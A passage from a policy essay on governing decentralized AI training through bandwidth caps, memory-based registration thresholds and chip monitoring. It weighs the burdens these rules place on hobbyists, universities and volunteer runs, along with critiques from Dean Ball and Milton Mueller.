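Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install simple monitors in a couple of person-weeks. The monitors record only the volume and rate of traffic, which protects customers' privacy. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls the software and the machine it runs on. Loading a model exceeds the cap, and the cap doesn't prevent training inside a group of machines that it treats as one unit. Reinforcement learning might stay within the cap, because most of the work consists of running the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test that, or more advanced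 forms of distributed training.

The cap suits a declared data centre that has promised only to run models, but not the company in the rented unit, which would break it by fine-tuning a client's model across two servers. In Rahman's simulation, cutting each node's connection from 100 megabits a second to 10 raises the number of nodes needed for 10²⁵ FLOP from 34 to 3,082, and the hardware cost from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Rahman still rejects capping every broadband connection because the burden on the public would be "extreme".

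### Who would bear the burden

Scher and colleagues chose their limit partly to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Universities are more likely to be affected, especially since the memory limit was added. Sites would have to register if they had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, not 4,000 as Rahman says. A department with 17 A100s would exceed that limit with about a third of the computing power that the speed limit allows.

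Volunteers would lose the most, because joining a run like INTELLECT-1 would make their machines part of a covered cluster under the proposed agreement. The organisers would have to move the hardware into monitored facilities, which defeats the purpose of pooling machines where they already are. A national law could be less strict and require only the organiser to register the run.

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball points out that universities and start-ups have much to gain from sharing chips. He also argues that evaders can use any threshold to work out how small to make each part. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small developers, as Heim and Koessler also warn, but raising it lets through smaller models that have become just as capable. Ball expects attempts at control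 to drive development out of sight, as in the "War on Drugs". When he wrote, it was unclear whether distributed training would work at scale, but Covenant-72B has since strengthened that part of his case.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, rejects the whole approach. He argues in *It's just distributed computing* that AI is a product of data, networks, software and computing power that are already everywhere, so governing it "means total control of distributed computing". He would regulate particular applications instead.

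This objection is persuasive against capping everyone's broadband, but much weaker against registering large groups of specialised chips, which few people own and few companies make. Ansari warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes hardware rules practical, may not last. Mueller's alternative has an advantage for enforcement, because a regulator that polices how a company uses a model doesn't need to know how many sites trained it. But it offers little to a government that wants to intervene before anyone uses the model, when finding a node would be most valuable.
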